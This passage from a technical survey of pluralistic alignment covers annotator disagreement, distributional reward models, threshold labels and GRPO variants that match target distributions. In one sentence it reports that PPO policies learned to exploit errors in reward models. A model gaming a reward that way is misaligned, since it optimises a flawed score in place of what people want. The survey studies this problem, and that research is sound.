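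In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote POPE, break crowd responses into separate claims and check how many of them a model makes, rather than comparing whole texts as before. They found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. POPE's test on style could not detect this failure.

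### Better weights, but for an average

Huang and colleagues present POPE as the first offline method for pluralistic alignment and describe earlier methods as typically online. But *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had already studied offline feedback from several parties. Its method estimates a separate reward for each party and combines the rewards under a chosen welfare rule. The optimisation is pessimistic, meaning that it discounts responses with uncertain reward estimates. This avoids favouring a response because of a few lucky votes, but it cannot discover opinions missing from the data, and the guarantees depend on how well the data cover the relevant responses.

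Remedies for noisy weights also existed before POPE. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict people's preferences, applies it to responses from the current policy, and uses weighted logged judgments to correct its errors. The estimate converges to the right value if either the prediction model or the logging probabilities are correct. The method also caps very large weights. Because the current policy supplies responses, this training is online, though people make no new judgments. The target is the average probability of beating the reference model's response, which still reduces disagreement among people to one number.

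Another remedy is to weight meanings instead of exact texts. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) computes weights over neighbourhoods of similar sentences. Suppose the old model produced an argument 2% of the time, in fifty wordings, and the new model produces it 20% of the time. The neighbourhood's weight is 10, even if the weights of individual wordings range from nearly zero to thousands. The log then covers an opinion if it contains any wording of it.

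Xiang and colleagues developed this idea into an estimator that needs no probabilities. They embed the old model's judged responses and the new model's unjudged ones, then use optimal transport to weight the old responses so that they resemble the new ones. Small language models predict a judgment for each new response, and the estimator uses the weighted errors of their predictions on the old responses as a correction. On public comparisons of chatbots, its average error in estimating GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate was 0.010, compared with 0.065 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.272 for inverse propensity scoring with estimated weights.

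This corrects for the noise and the missing probabilities, but it does not represent disagreement, because Xiang and colleagues assume a single "golden rater" whose judgment is the truth. If the log recorded who judged each response, a developer could run the estimator separately for each annotator type, though Xiang and colleagues did not try this. The method also needs samples from the new model and assumes that the old responses cover the same range of meaning. If the new model expresses an opinion that no old response expressed, the method substitutes the nearest judged response, which may argue the opposite.

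## 2024 to 2026: telling real disagreement from weak preference

A 60/40 vote looks the same whether it comes from two groups that consistently disagree or from people who all share one weak preference. From 2024, researchers studied datasets with several judgments per pair and built reward models meant to separate the two cases. They train these reward models offline, on fixed datasets, and train online only when they use a finished reward model in PPO.

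### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets whose creators had released only aggregated judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four judgments each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5.

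The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, annotators were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and recorded the apparent causes, often several for one pair.

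| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

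The team concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Even the table's last row concerns errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or consider unimportant. But the researchers looked for reasons in pairs they already knew annotators disagreed on, and most pairs differ in length or format, including those on which everyone agrees. The table shows that the disagreements have plausible reasons, but not that the same annotators would make the same choices again.

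*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, tested whether people repeat their own choices. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. Those who had called one response "much better" chose the same side 73.9% of the time, and those who had called it "slightly better" did so 58.6% of the time. The samples are too small to be sure of the difference. Still, preferences as unstable as the slight ones would produce many split votes even if annotators did not differ from one another. If all annotators had the same slight preference and picked response A 71% of the time, each would repeat a choice 59% of the time, ignoring ties, and four annotators would split on 74% of such pairs.

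Chance can also produce what looks like a conflict between groups. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) selected the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. But there would be about as many reversals if each of the four annotators independently had an 82% chance of picking the same response, again ignoring ties. Another of Jha's results is harder to attribute to weak preferences. The experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts differed on 48.1% of pairs when the two models being compared were of similar quality, and on 51.4% when one model was much better. If disagreement came mainly from near-equal responses, it should have fallen as the gap between the models grew. This evidence is indirect, since a much better model can still write a response no better than the weaker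 model's.

More annotators per pair give a better estimate of the split. Four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight even if the population is evenly divided. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per example, which reduces the standard error for an even split to 10 percentage points, from 25 with four annotators. They found that reward models and language model judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators. However, even a precisely measured 60/40 split could reflect either real disagreement between people or weak preferences within each person. To distinguish the two, researchers need several judgments from the same person.

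*RE-PO* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that dissent is a sign of unreliability. It estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. Llama 3 8B trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.1% on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as judge, compared with 36.7% for DPO. But the method can rate a careful annotator with unusual tastes as unreliable, and a higher win rate with a language model judge doesn't show that the annotators given less weight were careless.

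### Confident scores on divided pairs

Reward models trained on majority verdicts score the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. The average gap between its two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

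Training on every individual judgment made Bradley-Terry models less confident in general but did not help them detect pairs that divided annotators. On MultiPref, the average predicted win probability for the chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The team measured detection as the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on majority verdicts scored 0.458, and the one trained on all judgments scored 0.438. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

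Distributional models did better. On MultiPref, the original mean-and-variance model scored 0.549, and the team's version, which allows for correlation between the two scores, reached 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings on the five-point scale scored highest, at 0.648. These scores are above chance but low for a detector, since even the best model ranks a pair that annotators disagreed on below one they agreed on about a third of the time.

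### What a soft label can express

A soft label is the fraction of annotators who preferred a response. If three of four annotators choose A, its soft label is 0.75, while its majority label is 1. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can represent a split vote only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. It fits a soft label of 0.75 with a gap of 1.10, and an even split with a gap of zero. The gap is therefore zero both for two paraphrases that nobody can tell apart and for two essays on opposite sides of a bitter dispute that divides annotators evenly.

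The shrunken gap also affects other comparisons. Suppose annotators' scores are normally distributed. Response A is divisive, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Responses B and C have means of 0 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Annotators split evenly between A and B. They prefer C to B 92% of the time but prefer C to A only 69% of the time, because some of them score A very highly. A Bradley-Terry model that gives A and B equal scores must predict the same win rate for C against both. A model with a separate standard deviation for each response can fit all three results, but only if annotators compare each response with several others, which isn't possible in HelpSteer2 because it has only two responses per prompt.

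### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent a split vote with a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ whose weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ sum to one. Each function ranks one response in a pair firmly above the other. The set is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If that share is $p^*$, the calibration error is

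$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)]-p^*\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the set predicts a 70/30 vote if the first and third functions rank A higher.

Developers would then train one policy for each reward function. For each request, they could sample a policy according to its weight, show the user every policy's answer, or let the user choose. Sampling by weight would avoid one form of preference collapse, because a small $\beta$ would not change how often each policy answers, just as it does not change how often GDPO picks each belief.

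The set of reward functions can be fairly small in theory. If $k$ annotators drawn at random each contribute their own reward function, the expected squared error is at most $1/(4k)$, as in an opinion poll. Twenty-five functions are enough for a typical error of ten percentage points, but an error of one point could take 2,500. Developers can't build the set this way because they never see anyone's complete reward function, so the argument proves only that such a set exists. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair.

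Another theorem shows that developers can remove outlying reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. An outlier must disagree with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, the majority averages 63% of the votes, so even the best function disagrees with 37% of them. An outlier would have to disagree with more than 74%, so the theorem offers little protection on a dataset this divided.

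In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the reward functions one at a time. They fit the first to the soft labels and each later one to the remaining error, which is the observed share minus the share predicted by the functions trained so far. If 75% of annotators prefer A and the first function ranks A higher, the predicted share is 100%. The error is −25 points, so the second function learns to rank B higher. The team then refits the weights, which for this pair would ideally be 0.75 and 0.25.

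The published loss has a flaw. If the set already matches a vote exactly, the remainder is zero, and the loss is lowest when the new function strongly prefers whichever response is listed second. Including every pair in both orders would cancel this effect.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a collection of Reddit summaries. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest calibration error that any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six. This standard is easy to beat because a deterministic reward must predict 0% or 100% for every pair, so its squared error on a 75/25 vote is at least 0.0625. One Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1.10 would have no error on that pair. They did not report how well a single model's probabilities predicted the votes,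 so the experiment doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better than one trained on soft labels. The sets do provide different rankings from which to train different policies. The team checked that the rankings differed, using 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, but did not train the policies.

These rankings also don't necessarily belong to real groups of people. The divided crowd and the random crowd in the earlier example both split 50/50 on every pair. Two reward functions, one ranking the responses a, b, c and the other c, b, a, are perfectly calibrated for both crowds. But neither puts b first, even though b is the favourite of a third of the random crowd. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee accuracy on larger sets.

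The method also treats weak preferences as disagreement. If every annotator slightly prefers A and picks it 75% of the time, the calibrated set still gives a quarter of its weight to functions that rank B higher, and a quarter of requests would go to policies trained on those functions.

### Why comparisons leave the scale open

Mean-and-variance models have a separate number for disagreement, but comparisons alone do not determine its size. If two responses have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the first wins 76% of comparisons, because $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)=0.76$. With means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 2, the predicted win rate is the same, because $\Phi(2/\sqrt8)=0.76$. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves all preference probabilities unchanged.

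The multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The data therefore can't show that responses to one prompt are more divisive than responses to another. If a reward model's standard deviations are larger for one prompt than for another, the difference comes from how the network generalises between prompts.

The remedy is to ask how often a response's score exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two probabilities and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

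$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1,$$

where $r$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose a response passes a threshold of 0 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of 1 with probability 0.50. The corresponding values of $z$ are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 1. Doubling both would leave the first probability at 0.84 but raise the second to 0.69. One threshold would not have revealed the change.

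The thresholds must be far enough apart to give different information, but not so extreme that nearly every response passes or fails. Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true means and standard deviations, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets, the comparisons or the threshold labels.

In training, each labelled response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. The model predicts probabilities for these three outcomes, and training adds their cross-entropy, weighted by 0.1, to the loss on soft-labelled comparisons. Existing datasets rarely include such labels, so the team generated them with an outside scorer, either the public reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scorer's ratings.

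### Better scores, but for one verdict

The team trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of the models based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. RewardBench is a set of response pairs, each with one response designated as better.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Mean and variance | With Skywork thresholds | With DeepSeek Pro thresholds | With DeepSeek Flash thresholds |
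|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Thresholds improved the mean-and-variance model in all but one of the twelve cases. The gains were smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, where accuracy was 88.2% without thresholds and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes between chatbot responses, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 60.9% without thresholds and 60.5% to 61.3% with them.

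Much of the improvement may come from the outside scorer's knowledge rather than from a better account of disagreement. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the models in the table. Some of the new models trained with DeepSeek Flash labels outperformed Flash itself, so they do more than copy. But Fang and colleagues did not train a single-score model with the same labels, so their results don't separate the benefit of extra supervision from that of a well-defined variance.

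The policy experiments have a similar problem. Reward models trained on MultiPref guided a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results on 500 prompts. In best-of-N selection, where the policy writes up to 64 responses and the reward model picks one, the reward models with thresholds picked responses that UltraRM scored higher. Choosing by a low quantile instead of the mean improved the scores further. In PPO, policies trained with the threshold models kept scoring well throughout training, while scores for majority-label Bradley-Terry and the plain mean-and-variance model soon fell as the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

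Fixing the scale can't by itself explain the best-of-N gains, because doubling every mean and standard deviation also doubles every quantile, so the same response still comes first. The scale matters in PPO, where doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty. UltraRM gives each response a single score, so neither test shows whether the policies served a divided population better. PPO was online here, but it used prompts without new human judgments.

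### Whose disagreement the thresholds record

The two-threshold proof assumes that the labels come from the same spread of opinion as the comparisons. This was true in the team's simulation, where the program drew a score from each response's true distribution and checked it against the thresholds. The model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. With real text, however, an outside scorer gave each response one score, so the response always fell into the same category.

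If the scorer always places a response between the thresholds, the model minimizes the threshold loss by putting the mean between them and shrinking the standard deviation to zero. A larger standard deviation lowers the loss only when the model can't predict the category. The model therefore learns from these labels how hard the scorer is to predict, which isn't the same as how much people disagree.

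Language model judges also tend to favor one side when annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, a judge named a winner on 73.8% of divided MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where annotators agreed (73.1%). The team also used its distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge scored the complying response higher every time. The three judges that Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek judges rated six qualities, and a fixed formula gave conciseness a tenth of the total. The formula therefore applied the same preference to every response on length and detail, the most common source of disagreement among human annotators.

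The model can still learn about human disagreement from the soft-labelled comparisons. But the team discarded every evenly split pair, which removed the clearest cases of division along with the ties. In PersonalLLM, even the votes come from ten reward models, so good results on that dataset are not evidence about disagreement between people.

Human threshold labels would fit the theory better, and HelpSteer2's individual ratings could supply them. If four annotators rate a response 5, 4, 4 and 2, three rate it 3 or higher and one rates it 5. Thresholds of 3 and 5 then give a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Four ratings are too few for a reliable estimate for one response, but a reward model could pool ratings across similar responses. The standard deviation would still combine lasting differences between people with each person's inconsistency, unless some annotators rated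 the same responses again.

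## 2026: training a model's own samples to match a target distribution

PPO trains the policy to write whatever scores highest, because it receives one number per response, however well the reward model captures disagreement. In 2026, several teams instead rewarded the policy for matching target frequencies. If 30% of a population agrees with a statement and 70% disagrees, a model simulating that population should answer "agree" about 30% of the time. Neither answer is right or wrong on its own, but the policy can give one too often. Detecting this requires counting answers across many samples from the current policy, so the training is online, though people supply no new judgments. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) develops such a reward for target distributions stated in the prompt.

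### Models that can state a distribution but not sample from it

Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005, and asked it to flip the coin once. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678.

They found the same mismatch on other textbook distributions, such as the binomial and the geometric. On five families, the model named the distribution and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of targets, but its samples were far off. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Even a perfect sampler rarely matches a target exactly in a few hundred draws, so they subtracted the distance expected from a perfect sampler. The median of this excess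 error ranged from 0.37 to 0.82 across families.

The naming test is fairly easy, because the question describes the process and includes the parameter. When the team asked the model to list the outcomes with their probabilities, its lists were as wrong as its samples, with a median distance of 0.71. So this small model can identify a distribution without being able to write out its probabilities correctly.

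Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide stronger evidence that models can describe distributions more accurately than they can sample from them. Instruction-tuned models collapsed to a single output when asked to sample. Researchers often simulate surveys by prompting a model to answer as many different people and counting the answers. Compared with this method, asking the same model once to describe the whole distribution more than halved the error against human survey data. Instruction-tuned models sampled worse than their base models in every family the team could compare, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training.

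Changing how a model samples can do little about this, because the probabilities are already wrong before anything is drawn. Arabi and colleagues chose the best temperature for each target, with the target known in advance, and removed only 19% of the excess error. Four larger untrained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Adding an entropy bonus to reward variety raised the median error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. The bonus adds randomness even when the target calls for less, as with a coin that should almost always land on tails.

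### Why one score for the whole group teaches nothing

GRPO seems well suited to this problem because it already samples a group of responses to each prompt. Suppose the target is 30% "agree" and 70% "disagree", and the policy generates six "agree" responses and two "disagree" responses. The total variation distance between the sample and the target is 0.45. An obvious reward gives all eight responses a score of −0.45, so that groups closer to the target score higher.

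GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which is also −0.45, so every response gets an advantage of exactly zero, however well the samples match the target. In a ten-step trial of this reward, the gradient was zero at every step.

Arabi and colleagues tried to make the idea work by sampling 256 responses to one prompt, splitting them into four subgroups of 64, and comparing the subgroups' scores. This produces a crude signal, because every response in a subgroup gets the same credit, whether it is "agree" or "disagree". The objective is also slightly wrong. Training minimises the expected distance between 64 draws and the target distribution, which is above zero even for a policy that matches the target exactly. If the target gives one outcome a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 64 rare outcomes, a policy that matches it has an expected distance of 0.106. A policy that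 always gives the common outcome has a distance of 0.100, so the reward is higher for dropping the rare outcomes altogether.

On the training targets, excluding one family with many rare outcomes, this version ended with the same median error as the untrained model. But on families of distributions it had not seen in training, it removed 25% to 31% of the excess error, depending on the subgroup size, compared with 34% to 39% for the team's own method, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

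### A reward for each response

The solution is to reward each response according to how its own answer is doing. For a given response,

$$r = 2\,(q-p),$$

where $q$ is the target share of the answer it gives and $p$ is the share of that answer among the *other* responses in the group. The reward is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common. In the example:

| Answer | Number of responses | $q$ | $p$ | Reward | After subtracting the mean |
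|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 6 | 0.3 | 5/7 | −0.83 | −0.49 |
| Disagree | 2 | 0.7 | 1/7 | +1.11 | +1.46 |

The update makes "agree" less likely and "disagree" more likely. Although "agree" was penalized in this group, it would be rewarded in the next if only one of the eight responses said it. That response would get +0.60 before the mean is subtracted, because none of the others said "agree".

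Arabi and colleagues call this the witness advantage, after a statistical function that shows where two distributions differ. Responses that give no valid answer count as an extra outcome with a target share of zero.

The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. A version that gave each response only +1, 0 or −1 worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed where many outcomes are rare. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 either appears among the other 63 responses, which makes it look too common, or doesn't, which makes it look too rare. This reward is therefore positive on average until the policy gives the outcome a probability of about 0.011, roughly ten times the target. On targets with many rare outcomes, the median distance ended at 0.60 with signs only and 0.10 with the full reward.

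For the same reason, the method leaves out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If the target were 74/26, the group of six and two would nearly match it, and the final rewards would be only −0.05 and +0.14. After division by the standard deviation, they would be identical to the rewards for the 30/70 target, so the policy update would be equally strong in both cases.

### What the theory guarantees

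Write $\pi(x)$ for the policy's probability of giving answer $x$. The squared distance from the target is

$$D=\sum_x\big(\pi(x)-q(x)\big)^2,$$

which is zero only when the policy matches the target exactly. Raising $\pi(x)$ slightly changes $-D$ at a rate of $2(q(x)-\pi(x))$. The policy's true probabilities are usually too expensive to compute, but the share of an answer among the other responses equals $\pi(x)$ on average. The reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of that rate, and Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update is gradient descent on $D$, whatever the group size.

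That result holds before GRPO subtracts the mean. Subtracting a constant would not affect the expected update, but the group's mean is not a constant, since each response helps to determine the rewards of the others. With groups of $G$ responses, the expected update becomes

$$-\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla D+\frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\sum_x\pi(x)^2.$$

The second sum is the probability that two responses give the same answer, so the extra term pushes the policy to concentrate on fewer answers. If the policy can represent any distribution and $G$ is at least 3, the best policy under this objective is within $1/(G-2)$ of the target in total variation. For a 30/70 target, this policy gives 26.7/73.3 with groups of eight and 29.7/70.3 with groups of 64. With groups of two, the frequencies cancel out and the best policy always gives the most common answer, which is preference collapse. If each response counted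 itself when measuring how common its answer was, the bound on the error would double.

The team proved where the optimum lies, but not that training with the mean subtracted always reaches it. In a simulation with 45 targets, every probability came within 0.003 of the optimum. The theory also leaves out the KL penalty, which the team kept at a small weight of 0.02 in the experiments. Even this weight matters for a target as lopsided as the coin's, because with the penalty in its standard form, the best policy would still give heads 2% to 3% of the time.

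### Results on coins, new distributions and opinions

Training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. The coin's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is much closer to the stated 0.005 but still about eight times as high.

The main comparison was with supervised training on the same targets. That method minimises cross-entropy over a list of valid answers, so it needs no samples from the policy. The first three rows of the table give median excess error, and the first two of those rows exclude the family with many rare outcomes. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

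| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Per-response reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy matched familiar distributions better, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities. The damage may come from the training setup rather than the lack of fresh samples, so this is not a clean comparison of offline with online training. The cross-entropy run had no KL penalty and five times the learning rate, and Arabi and colleagues say they did not tune it to preserve other abilities. They also note that an earlier team trained with cross-entropy for at most 50 steps, adjusting far fewer parameters, and reported little change on a chat benchmark.

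The 36% improvement on new families was also uneven. One family improved from 0.606 to 0.139, while another got slightly worse. A model trained on a single geometric distribution cut the overall error by 33%, but mostly on two of the five families, and it did worse than the untrained model on two others. Some of the transfer therefore seems to come from similarity between the distributions' shapes rather than from a general skill at following stated probabilities.

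For opinions, the team trained the model on two kinds of prompt. One described urns of coloured balls, and the other gave GlobalOpinionQA questions with one country's answer shares. The team then tested the model on new questions and on a third task, not used in training, about which books different groups of readers prefer.

| Test | Before training | After training | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
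| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Urns and opinions, probabilities removed | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

MMLU fell by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain.

In the first three rows, the prompt lists every answer with its probability to three decimal places. The model learns to follow these numbers, and it would follow invented ones just as well. It learns nothing from annotators, and somebody has to know the distribution before writing the prompt. Yao and colleagues' GDPO instead stores a survey's proportions in the model by calibrating a belief token to the survey counts. The last row is closer to GDPO, because the model must infer the distribution from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. But that row combines the two kinds of question, so it does not show how accurately the model estimates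 any country's opinions. Every task also involves choosing one option from a short list, and the team leaves free text to future work.

### When the target comes from a survey

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar reward but keeps the target out of the prompt. Each prompt describes one American survey respondent by age, party, religion and nine other attributes, and asks how that person answered a question. The distribution only appears across many prompts. During training, a running average tracks how often the policy gives each answer for each demographic group, such as Republicans. For each respondent, the algorithm picks one of that person's groups at random. The reward for an answer is its share among the group's real respondents minus its running share among the policy's answers for that group. For ordered answers,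 the algorithm compares cumulative shares instead. A second reward, weighted equally, is for matching the respondent's actual answer.

They trained Qwen3-4B on opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the survey was 34.5% lower than with training for accuracy alone on questions used in training, and 14.6% lower on new questions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 51.6% to 52.4% on the first set and from 53.5% to 53.1% on the second.

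The two rewards conflict, which may explain why the improvement was not larger. Suppose a group splits 60/40 and the prompt doesn't indicate who is on which side. Always giving the majority's answer is right 60% of the time, while answering in proportion is right only 52% of the time. With equal weights, and ignoring the KL penalty and GRPO's rescaling, the combined reward for a question with two unordered answers is highest when the model splits its answers 70/30. If the group splits 75/25 or more unevenly, the combined reward is highest when the model always gives the majority's answer.

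Supervised training on the survey's distributions matched them far more closely than the new method did, with a divergence of 0.0075 on the training questions, compared with 0.0679. But it lost most of the differences between groups. Ma and colleagues measured how each group's answers differed from the overall answer, then correlated the model's differences with the survey's. The correlation was 0.077 after supervised training, 0.218 for the untrained model and 0.329 with the new reward. Giving every group the national proportions produces a divergence of 0.0071 and a correlation of about zero. A low average divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the groups within a population.

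### Categories that disappear from the samples

Counting the policy's own samples can give no learning signal when the policy rarely produces one of the answers, a problem that stored data do not share. If the policy already answers "agree" 99% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no "disagree" 92% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time. All the responses in such a group get the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for each.

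Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, ran into this problem at Meta. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in a set mixture of five languages, and programming problems in a set mixture of five programming languages. Before this training, the model wrote nearly everything in English and Python, so they first fine-tuned it until all five categories appeared. Even so, in some runs a wanted category later fell to less than 2% of responses.

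They compared the reward $q-p$ with three alternatives derived from other distance measures. One, $q/p-1$, comes from the KL divergence. If a category has a target of 30% and a current share of 1%, $q-p$ gives 0.29 and $q/p-1$ gives 29, so $q/p-1$ corrects much more strongly on the rare occasions when the category appears. For targets that excluded two of the five categories, $q-p$ gave the worst fit on all three datasets. On programming, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.095 with $q-p$ and 0.006 with the best alternative.

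These policies solved 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points fewer problems than a policy trained only for correctness. Part of that drop may come from the targets, which moved the model away from the programming languages it is best at. A policy simulating opinions would not have the same trade-off, because its task has no correct answer.

### Personalized GRPO: comparing users with their own group

Other methods from 2026 also modify GRPO for people with different preferences, but they don't try to match proportions. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters and change the yardstick for each reward. Instead of comparing a response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, Personalized GRPO compares it with all earlier rewards for the same cluster $c$:

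$$A=\frac{r-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the running mean and standard deviation. If one cluster's rewards average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, a response that scores 0.5 counts as poor for the first and good for the second.

The motivation for the new method is that ordinary GRPO favours some clusters. Wang and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0 or 1 and three clusters whose responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. After GRPO's normalisation, the average size of the training signal is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the 50% cluster has the most influence. But the new method's formula gives the same three numbers, because a cluster with a success rate of $\rho$ has mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. The example therefore doesn't explain why the method should help. Subtracting the running mean doesn't change the expected update either,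 once that mean has settled. The remaining difference is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards for one prompt, while the new method divides by the spread for the whole cluster.

The main test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with ten clusters based on users' age, gender and occupation. Qwen3-8B had to pick the film a user watched next. Accuracy was 75.7% with the new method and 71.9% with ordinary GRPO, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 11.3 points with the new method and 12.5 with GRPO. Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 65.8% and 63.8% for choices among four films, without explaining the difference. Accuracy was 73.0% with a single cluster for everyone and 72.0% with randomly assigned clusters, so most of the gain depended on meaningful clusters.

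For writing reviews and describing music, Wang and colleagues also compared their method with GDPO, Yao and colleagues' offline method. GDPO did worst on nearly every measure. On book reviews by Qwen3-8B, for instance, GDPO's word overlap with a real review was 0.50, compared with 0.61 for both versions of GRPO. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that off-policy learning suits the task poorly. However, both GRPO versions trained on rewards for overlap with a reference text, which the test also measured. The test did not measure proportions of opinions, which are GDPO's target.

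These rewards depended on which film a user watched next or how closely a text resembled a reference, not on annotators' votes. The policy still maximises a reward for each user, and the method does not prevent it from giving everyone in a cluster the same answer.

### Several views in one response

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a third use of GRPO, training a model to include several views in each response. Ordinary GRPO works here because each response can be scored on how well it covers those views. When the target is a distribution, the score belongs to the whole group, so it gives GRPO no signal for comparing responses.

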